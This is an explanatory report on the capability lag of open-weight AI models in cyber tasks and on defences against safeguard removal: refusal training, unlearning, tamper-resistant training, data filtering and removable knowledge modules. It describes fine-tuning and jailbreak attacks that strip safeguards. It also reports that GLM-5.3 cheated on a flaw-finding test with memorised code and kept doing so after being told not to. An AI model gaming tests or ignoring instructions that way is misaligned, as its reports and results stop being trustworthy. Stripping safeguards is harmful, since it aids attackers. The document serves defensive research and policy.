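The lag varies even more between individual tests. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. When every good model gets nearly everything right, the measured lag is close to zero, whatever the models' real abilities. On PortBench, where models must rewrite a software tool in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%.

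PortBench is private, which probably matters as much as its difficulty. GLM-5.2 scored significantly below Claude Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote itself, so that no model could have trained on it. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

Memory is a problem in cyber tests as well. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, to find them. The model used code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In separate tests, GLM-5.3 kept using remembered code after Irregular told it not to. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory too, so it isn't clear whether this makes the lag look shorter or longer than it is.

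Open models seem to fall furthest behind on long tasks. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 showed about as much technical depth as GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on short, well-defined problems, but it completed none of the multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in a closed model eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2.

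### Kimi K3 and the gap in writing exploits

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, and two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together before the weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focuses on exploits, which are working attacks that use a software flaw.

The main test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets in exploiting each one. Crashing the program is a low level, and the highest is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading US models achieved arbitrary code execution on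 an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did not achieve it on any.

K3 did better on "The Last Ones". It reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models, and it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. No model had completed it until the spring, when Mythos Preview and then GPT-5.5 did, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in only two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Judged by its best run, K3 was about three months behind the closed models.

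A later test helps explain the difference. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 particularly good at adapting publicly known exploit techniques and at turning partial access into a complete attack. Those skills help a lot on a weakly defended network but less against Chrome.

The institutes call their assessment preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the filters around the US models to measure the models' full ability. Ordinary customers can't do that, and K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits, so someone planning an attack might get more help from K3 than from a stronger closed model.

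### How GLM-5.3 narrowed it

The wide gap in exploit writing soon narrowed. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, reporting an ExploitBench score of 54.4% against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Z.ai also reported that GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead of Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, but far behind on ExploitGym, where it completed 130 attack tasks in six hours to Mythos 5's 247, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The apparent lag therefore depends heavily on the test used.

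Anthropic then ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) that the model produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. In May, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview could reach the top level on 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model could do so even once without special software. So an ability that only one closed model had in the spring was available in a downloadable model about four months later, by the end of August.

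Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open-weight models look dangerous. But Japan's AI Safety Institute also found a big jump. GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Broader measures show a longer lag. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months behind on an index that combines several cyber tests. In September, Epoch had found about the same lag on a very different skill, interpreting photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

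In November the Israeli company A Security tested how well models find flaws in web applications it had generated for the test, so no model could have seen them before. DeepSeek's small V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in each run. GLM-5.3 found 86%, as did the best of five closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. These two open-weight models therefore did not trail those five closed models on this task. The test left out Anthropic's models, and every model worked inside A Security's own four-agent system, which may have narrowed the differences between their results.

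### How much of the catching up is distillation?

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. This is much cheaper than working out from scratch how to produce answers that good. Distillation can't close the gap completely, though, because the developer has to wait until the stronger model is available, then collect its answers and train on them. It also can't copy anything that doesn't appear in those answers.

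Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to improve K3. The Decoder argues that K3's uneven results fit the accusation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would be good at general knowledge and programming but poor at writing exploits. But the results would look the same if Moonshot had never trained K3 to write exploits. Fable 5 had also been out for only about a month when K3 launched, so its answers could have affected only the later stages of K3's training.

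GLM-5.3 is harder to explain this way, because it got better specifically at writing exploits. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai says that it built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. If closed services mostly refuse to write exploits, Z.ai probably had to find another way to teach them. This doesn't rule out distillation in general, since a developer would also use another model's answers during post-training.

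Measuring how much distillation contributes would require training the same model with and without the borrowed answers, which only the developers are in a position to do. If distillation accounts for most of open models' progress, closed developers could widen the gap by guarding their models' outputs better. If it accounts for little, open models will go on catching up regardless.

### Chips, better methods and withheld models

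Open-weight developers have trained competitive models with far less computing power than their closed rivals. In Epoch's data, Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 11 times as many, though Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the index, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5. Better training methods or distillation could explain why K2.5 needed less computing power.

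Better methods don't necessarily shrink the lag, because closed developers can use them too, and with more chips. They help the followers most when they become public or leave so much room for improvement that extra chips hardly matter. More chips also help the followers directly. Kratsios alleges that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300s, which are subject to US export controls. If so, K3's progress is a poor guide to what a developer could do without those chips.

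When closed developers hold back their best models, the measured lag understates the real one. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and an open-weight model matches it in August. Measured from release, the lag is three months, but the company was really seven months ahead. Holding a model back also prevents others from distilling it by training on its answers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already make organisations register before they can use the models most capable of writing exploits. Restrictions like these could slow open-weight developers down even while the published figures show them catching up.

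### When might an open model match Mythos 5?

If open-weight models trail by AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months, one would match Mythos 5's 78.0% on ExploitBench between mid-December 2026 and mid-March 2027. This counts from 14 August 2026, the day Z.ai published the comparison. Mythos 5 was already out by then, so counting from its release would give earlier dates. Recent GLM scores lend the projection some support. GLM-5.3 scored 24 points below Mythos 5 in August, but about 30 points above the institutes' figure for GLM-5.2, a model two months older.

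AISI estimated the lag of 4 to 7 months by matching open models to closed ones from November 2025 to February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen, and AISI says it can't predict from this estimate whether open models will make similar jumps.

A jump at the frontier can lengthen the lag. In a hypothetical case where open models gain 2 points a month and the frontier is 8 points ahead, they need four months to reach its current level. If the frontier suddenly gains another 8 points, they need eight months, unless they speed up as well. A past lag is a good guide to the future lag only while both sides keep improving at the same pace.

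Open models did catch up faster in exploit writing. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview after about four months, so the April jump did not lengthen the lag there. This result covers only one model and one skill, and GLM-5.3 was still 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch's wider index. But anyone using the lag to plan defences should probably assume the shorter figure, because a hospital that counts on seven months and gets four would lose almost half its time to prepare.

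## Why do safeguards added after training fail in open-weight models?

Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves what the model knows in place, so anyone with the weights can undo it cheaply.

### What refusal training leaves behind

A model whose initial training text includes virology papers learns some virology. Refusal training later adjusts the weights until the model is likely to decline dangerous requests, but it does not reward the model for forgetting virology. Forgetting it would make the model less useful, since medical students also ask about viruses.

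A little more training can make refusals unlikely again without teaching the model any science. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured compliance and knowledge separately. They removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama-3 models and asked them AI-written questions about biological weapons. The intact models typically complied with fewer than 5% of these requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%.

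To test knowledge, the researchers used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on expert material that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal couldn't hide the model's knowledge. Removing the safeguards barely changed the scores.

### Losing safeguards by accident

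Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that even fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can weaken a model's safeguards, according to Dombrowski and colleagues.

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its safeguards, probably in large part because the data contains no refusals to reinforce them. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters. The model gets better at writing letters, but it may also become less likely to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help making nerve gas. The hospital may never notice, because its doctors don't make such requests. If it then shares the model, it unintentionally gives other people a copy with weaker safeguards.

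Researchers have since found other ways to damage safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists pruning and quantization, two common ways of shrinking a model to fit on cheaper hardware, among the changes that can impair a model's safety. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning on one narrow task can make a model misbehave much more broadly, which matters for loss of control as well as misuse.

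People also remove safeguards on purpose. According to Casper and colleagues, they have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, so an attacker often doesn't have to remove them himself or herself.

### Can a finished model forget?

Unlearning is further training meant to make a finished model lose particular knowledge. The developer prepares one set of dangerous text for the model to forget and another set of text for it to retain. Some methods raise the model's prediction error on the first set while keeping it low on the second. Others disrupt the model's internal activity when it processes the first set.

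Unlearning can work at first, but fine-tuning can undo most of its effect. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tested RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representations of hazardous knowledge, on a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters. RMU cut the model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 70.5% to 31.2%, where guessing would get 25%, and lowered its scores on other subjects by less than two points. Across 26 different fine-tuning attacks, the biology score then averaged 64.9%, restoring about 86% of what unlearning had removed.

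Newer methods have the same problem. Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning has consistently undone the effects of the best unlearning algorithms within dozens of steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights.

When fine-tuning restores a model's score on a subject it had supposedly unlearned, the fine-tuning may have taught it the subject again. But Dombrowski and colleagues cite a study in which researchers extracted supposedly unlearned information by changing models' internal activity as they ran, without further training, so that information must still have been in the weights. Casper and colleagues suspect there may be a basic limit to how deeply any method can remove knowledge that a model has already learned.

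Another possible safeguard is to teach a model false beliefs about dangerous procedures, so that someone who gets past its refusals receives wrong instructions. So far, these beliefs haven't generalised reliably, and changing one belief can disturb others.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make a safeguard survive fine-tuning by simulating the attack during training. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and repeats a cycle:

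1. Copy the model and let a simulated attacker fine-tune the copy for 64 steps.
2. Measure how well the attack worked.
3. Adjust the original model's weights so that such attacks work less well, while penalising any loss of ordinary ability.

For dangerous knowledge they ran this cycle 750 times. In symbols, they looked for the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ₁ · E[L_attack(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_ordinary(θ)

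Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after an attack, and E is an average over different attacks. L_attack is low when the attacked copy still lacks the dangerous knowledge, and L_ordinary is low when the original model still handles ordinary text well. The two λs set how much each goal counts. For biology, resisting attacks counted four times as much as handling ordinary text.

Tamirisa and colleagues got better results when L_attack rewarded uncertainty, so that the attacked copy spread its predictions widely over the possible next tokens, than when it rewarded large prediction errors. Rewarding large errors taught the model to produce huge ones during the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. The model trained for uncertainty eventually resisted the simulated attacker for all 64 steps.

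They then tested TAR against real fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives scores on the WMDP questions, averaged over the attacks.

| Subject | No defence | RMU after attacks | TAR after attacks | Loss on other subjects with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 12.6 points |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 11.7 points |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 7.5 points |

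TAR kept the model's accuracy close to random guessing, which no earlier method had done. But it also lowered the model's general knowledge score by ten points, a large loss that a developer competing on test scores would be very reluctant to accept.

TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. The TAR model also scored lower on conversation, at 6.3 out of 10 compared with 8.1. The difference between the two uses of TAR makes some sense, because a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, and an attack only has to remove the refusals.

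### How long do the defences really last?

The people who invent a defence usually choose the attacks that test it, but a real attacker can choose others. Tamirisa and colleagues tried to account for this by adding attacks that broke early versions of their defence, TAR, to their tests. They also reported that TAR resisted some kinds of fine-tuning less well than others. The title of the paper on RepNoise, another defence, says that it "effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning", but after Tamirisa and colleagues attacked it, jailbreaks succeeded 74.5% of the time.

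A few months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined both TAR and RepNoise in *On evaluating the durability of safeguards for open-weight LLMs* (2024). Dombrowski and colleagues conclude from this work that small changes in fine-tuning settings can remove even safeguards designed to resist tampering, which they describe as "relatively brittle".

Average scores can hide such failures, because an attacker can try every attack and keep the model produced by the most successful one. Suppose four of the 26 biology attacks on TAR had restored all of the lost knowledge and the other 22 had restored none. The average score would have been 34.6%, almost the same as the 35.2% that Tamirisa and colleagues reported.

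Comparisons of how long defences last can also mislead because the results use different units. Papers that introduce a defence often report that it withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other teams do the testing, according to Casper and colleagues, the best defences last for several hundred training steps. One step normally uses a batch of examples, so 300 steps with 32 examples each would use 9,600 examples. Without the batch size, it's hard to tell how much of the difference is real.

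Even a defence that lasts for thousands of training steps might not delay an attacker much. Casper and colleagues point out that an attack of this length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they don't know how hard it would be to get suitable training data. Attacking a model the size of Kimi K3 would cost far more, but to keep a copy without safeguards off the internet, the defence has to withstand the most capable group willing to post one. Researchers are still working out why that is so difficult. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), for example, examines why defences erode when an attacker keeps training.

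### Filters shipped with the weights

Developers including Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have published filters to go with their open-weight models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Mistral's Shieldstral screens text and images against rules written in plain language, and Mistral says it performs as well as models seven times its size.

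This kind of filter doesn't depend on the main model's refusals, so it can still catch a dangerous request after careless fine-tuning has weakened them. That makes it useful to the hospital, but however accurate the filter is, someone who wants the dangerous answer can switch it off.

### Measuring the safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues propose a measure of how much dangerous capability a model's safeguards are holding back. They first estimate the model's effective dangerous capability, then compare it with and without safeguards:

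effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × knowledge score

safety gap = capability with safeguards removed − capability with safeguards intact

They multiply the two scores because an attacker needs a model that both complies and answers correctly. The smallest Llama-3 model they tested, with 1 billion parameters, scored about 55% on the WMDP biology questions, and the largest, with 405 billion, scored about 85%. If both complied with 5% of dangerous requests with their safeguards intact and 95% with them removed, the safety gap would be 0.50 for the small model and 0.77 for the large one. Actual compliance varied between models, but the gap still grew with size in both families they studied, Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5.

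With safeguards intact, most of the Llama models scored below 0.05 whatever their size. Someone who tested only the intact versions could conclude that the largest was about as safe as the smallest.

The measure may understate how fast the danger grows. Random guessing scores 25% on these questions, so the small model's 55% includes a fair number of lucky guesses. Corrected for guessing, the two scores become 40% and 80%, so the large model's score is twice the small one's. The questions are also only stand-ins for dangerous ones, and if models do worse on dangerous questions, the measure overstates what an attacker would gain.

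Removing safeguards can also make a model worse at other tasks. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 points. But the larger models lost less, and another removal technique had little effect on quality.

### GLM-5.2 and the missing refusals

A model can also have a small safety gap because it rarely refuses requests, which leaves an attacker few refusals to remove. In 2026 the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking tasks and a set of biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and it refused none of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it, The Next Web reports.

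CAISI, which ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, got a more mixed result. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it resisted publicly known jailbreaks fairly well. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing a working exploit over many steps. It also complied with sensitive biology requests more often than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested.

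The two evaluations are compatible if GLM-5.2 reacts mainly to openly malicious wording. Reacting to wording is a weak safeguard in cybersecurity, where an attacker and a company testing its own network may ask for the same thing. CAISI's comparison is also somewhat unfair to GLM-5.2 as a test of training, because the US models had their developers' filters switched on. It seems fair enough for judging risk, since ordinary customers of the US models get those filters too.

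Safeguards on closed models can fail too. Researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that work on almost any request to xAI's Grok 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web. However, both companies can still patch their models.

Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3. It delayed releasing the weights and set up tiered access for selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model may well refuse more because of the delay, but someone who downloads it can still train those refusals away.

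### What current methods can assure

Casper and colleagues survey 16 open technical problems in managing open-weight models, from choosing training data and resisting tampering to testing altered models, widening access in stages, and tracing models after release. They say that the methods developers of closed models rely on, such as safety training, filters and enforcement of usage rules, give no reliable assurance once the weights are public. They write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that tamper resistance can at most make this burdensome.

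They still think the work is worthwhile and that combining several imperfect methods could reduce risk substantially. Existing tamper-resistant training has covered only a narrow range of attacks, so a wider range might help. Running it for longer, or starting it before the model's main training ends, might also help.

Developers show little sign of trying to make their safeguards resist tampering. The survey examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI's gpt-oss reported tests in which the developer fine-tuned the model as an adversary would. The survey acknowledges that some developers may do more than they publish, but it also says that private companies have limited incentives to do this work. Tamirisa and colleagues think the law might provide an incentive, because a developer may have failed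 to take reasonable care, and could be liable, if criminals can easily adapt its model to cause serious harm.

The survey's most encouraging evidence comes from filtering entire scientific fields out of the training data. Some models trained this way have resisted thousands of fine-tuning steps, probably because they have no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover.

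## Can a model be trained without the dangerous knowledge?

Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. An attacker who downloads the model then has to teach it the subject, which should take much more work than removing its trained refusals.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this idea in biology. They trained language models from scratch with and without text on weapons-related biology, then tried to put the missing knowledge back.

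### A filter in two stages

The training data for a language model includes at least hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for experts to read. The team therefore built a cheap filter that sorts them in two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which the team drew up by having Meta's Llama 3.3 pick out key terms from 24,453 documents on weapons-related biology. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data.
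2. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, reads the documents with two or more terms and estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The program deletes those that score above a set threshold.

The first stage needs only simple text searches, and about 92% of the documents passed it. That left about 8% for the second stage, which used less than 1% as much computation as training the language model did. The whole job took about a day and a half on 80 AI chips.

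The second stage is there because a blocklist doesn't account for context. A school textbook may use the word "pathogen" as often as a paper on making viruses more infectious. But the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their strong filter skipped the second stage and deleted everything the blocklist had flagged, about one document in twelve. Their weak filter did the same for most of the training but used both stages in a final phase with a lot of scientific and instructional text. In that phase, it deleted 5.0% of documents, compared with 9.4% for the strong filter.

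### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered text and an otherwise identical model on unfiltered text. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, using a little of the filtered text twice to reach that total. Any difference between the models should therefore come from which documents they were trained on, not from the amount of training.

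The researchers also compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the best earlier methods, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity on dangerous text much as RMU does. One variant also alters the model's internal activity during training to provoke the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model against that behaviour.

The team measured knowledge with the WMDP biology questions, but first had to fix the test because always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, against 25% for random guessing. They dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each option without seeing the others.

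The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. They also scored below the unfiltered model on ordinary multiple choice, though circuit breaking lowered scores slightly further.

The filter did not measurably reduce performance on the team's tests of 53 non-biology academic subjects, everyday physical reasoning and reading comprehension. By comparison, Tamirisa and colleagues' TAR method lowered a model's general knowledge score by ten points. However, O'Brien and colleagues warn that deleting so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

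### Ten thousand steps of retraining

The researchers attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 documents behind the blocklist. They went through the documents twice, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack, whereas attackers had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps.

The attack used about 1/1,800 as much text as the models were originally trained on. That is plenty to change how a model responds, but apparently too little to teach it a field that its original training barely covered.

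Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology either, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model on its discharge letters is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

An attack that directly altered the filtered models' internal activity, using changes tuned on 32 sample questions, was surprisingly effective at raising their multiple-choice scores. The same attack failed when the models had to rate each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models tricks for multiple-choice tests rather than biology.

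Ten thousand steps is still a small obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and a group that can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. The WMDP documents and questions cost over $200,000 to make, even though they are only harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. The researchers guess that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. But published papers are cheap to collect for someone who knows which ones to pick, and nobody knows how much data an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

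The team also tried replacing the missing facts with false ones. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two false versions of the dangerous documents, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one with drastic changes. They then mixed these into the final phase of training. This worked no better than filtering alone. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped the models guess.

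### When the answer is in the prompt

A filtered model lacks certain facts, but it can still use them if they are in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, again with Claude's help, and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the abstract was included.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely stopped it from using the abstracts. But none of the defences held when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstracts, both of which an attacker who has the weights can easily do.

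O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This is convincing when one abstract contains the whole answer, as in their test, but less so when a capable AI agent could go through hundreds of papers, pick out the useful details and explain to a beginner how they fit together. That might be most of the help a beginner needs, and a test with single abstracts doesn't measure it.

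A filtered model can still use sensitive information placed in its prompt, and for closed models this can even be an advantage. A developer could train one filtered model and give vetted scientists a database of the sensitive papers to use with it.

### Knowledge in removable modules

Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of knowledge. A developer would have to train two models to offer vaccine researchers a version with advanced virology and everyone else a version without it. For frontier models, this would be far too expensive.

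Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get both from one training run. Their method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), comes from the company AE Studio, working with Anthropic. It collects each dangerous subject in its own removable part of the model:

1. Before training, the developer adds a small module of extra weights to every layer of the model for each dangerous subject.
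2. When the model reads virology text, it uses its general weights and its virology module together to predict the next token.
3. The training program then corrects the prediction mainly by adjusting the virology module. It updates the general weights less often, or freezes them completely.
4. On ordinary text, the general weights learn as usual. The program occasionally switches on a random module, so that the model's general abilities work whichever modules it has later.
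5. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, and most of the virology knowledge goes with it.

The "gradient" in the name is the set of corrections that the program calculates after each prediction. GRAM controls which weights receive them.

One training run with four modules yields 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model, because each module can be present or absent. Filtering would need 16 separate runs. A developer could publish the weights with all four modules deleted and keep the complete model on its own servers for approved users. If the developer only switched the modules off, anyone who downloaded the weights could switch them back on.

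### How well do the modules work?

Roland and colleagues measure what a model has kept or lost by comparing it with a baseline model trained on all the data:

compute ratio = training the baseline needed to predict text equally well ÷ the baseline's full training

A model with a compute ratio of 0.5 on virology predicts virology text as well as the baseline did halfway through training. A good result is a ratio near 1 on everything the developer wants to keep and a low ratio on whatever the developer removes.

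The first experiment used two million short children's stories on 48 topics, such as aliens. A model with 26 million parameters learned four of the topics in separate modules. After a module was deleted, the model did almost exactly as well as one that had never read stories on that module's topic.

In the second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of programming. Each subject supplied about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion for general text. Deleting the modules worked nearly as well as filtering, and general ability stayed close to the baseline. On the subjects the researchers chose to keep, GRAM did better than filtering.

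The team then fine-tuned the models on dangerous text to see whether the knowledge would return. GRAM and filtering both resisted relearning well. The team also tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method, on a finished model. That model recovered almost to the baseline, so MaxEnt had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

A simpler method, LoRA, did about as well as GRAM in these tests. It starts with a filtered model and trains a small removable add-on for each subject. But the four add-ons interfered with one another when used together, while GRAM's modules did not.

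GRAM also handled unlabelled data better than filtering did, which may matter more in practice because nobody can label the whole internet accurately. With labels removed from half of the text, filtering let unlabelled virology through as ordinary text. GRAM kept all the modules switched on for unlabelled text, and the virology module still absorbed much of the virology. Deleting that module removed more knowledge than filtering had.

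The team trained GRAM at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, to see whether the method would work in larger models. GRAM performed about as well as filtering at every size, with a fifth of the training compute. Larger models fell further behind their baselines on virology after the deletion and recovered less when the team fine-tuned them.

These results are relative, though, and in absolute terms the larger models were still better than smaller ones at the subjects whose modules had been removed. An attacker cares about how much a model knows in absolute terms, so a very large model without its virology module might still be more useful to them than a small model with one.

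The experiments also measured only how well the models predict text, not what someone could do with their help. Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the research early and says the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

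In October 2026 Moonshot AI tried removing dangerous data from the training of a much larger model, K3.1 Pro. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with far more post-training, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws grew as this training increased.

According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the growth to security material mixed into the general data for an intermediate stage of training and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open-weight release, the company removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

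It then measured the difference on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control by running code of its choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

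| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| K3 | 33.3% |

Removing the data doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Without the removal, the new training would have raised K3's score by 57 points. The removal reduced that gain by about 9.5 points.

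Most of the skill may have come from learning to program better in general. Or K3 may have already learned a lot about security in its original training, which Moonshot did not filter, and the later training may have made this knowledge easier to use. Filtering from the start of training might therefore remove more than Moonshot's filter did, but it would require training a new model from scratch.

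Without the security data, K3.1 Pro came second among open-weight models on this test, behind DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. It would have come first with the data. Leaving the data out limits what the release adds to the hacking ability already available for download, but an attacker can still use the DeepSeek model.

High scores on this test don't mean that a model can break into anything. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but did not fully exploit any of the Chrome flaws when UK AISI and CAISI tested it. Outsiders can run such tests on the released K3.1 Pro too, but they can't measure what the cut removed without the version trained with the security data, which Moonshot did not release.

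The model seems to have kept its programming ability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. It also scored 61.2% on Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, compared with 55.95% for K3. These scores don't show whether the version with the security data was even better at programming.

### Similar steps at Alibaba and Tencent

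Two other large Chinese developers also made cuts in November. Alibaba removed material on attacking systems from the training data of Qwen4-Max but kept material on finding, checking and fixing flaws, according to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026). The company's own experts concluded that the model had become substantially better at defence and safer against offensive use. Alibaba also kept the weights private, so it can add filters and monitoring.

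Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it. The reduction should survive fine-tuning of the downloaded weights better if Tencent removed the relevant training data than if it trained the finished model not to use those functions.

Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, thinks removing offensive material from training balances cost and effectiveness well, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). The companies may also have had legal reasons. On 16 October, a week before Moonshot's announcement, the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, though Moonshot had probably begun the training before then.

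### Why is biology easier to leave out than hacking?

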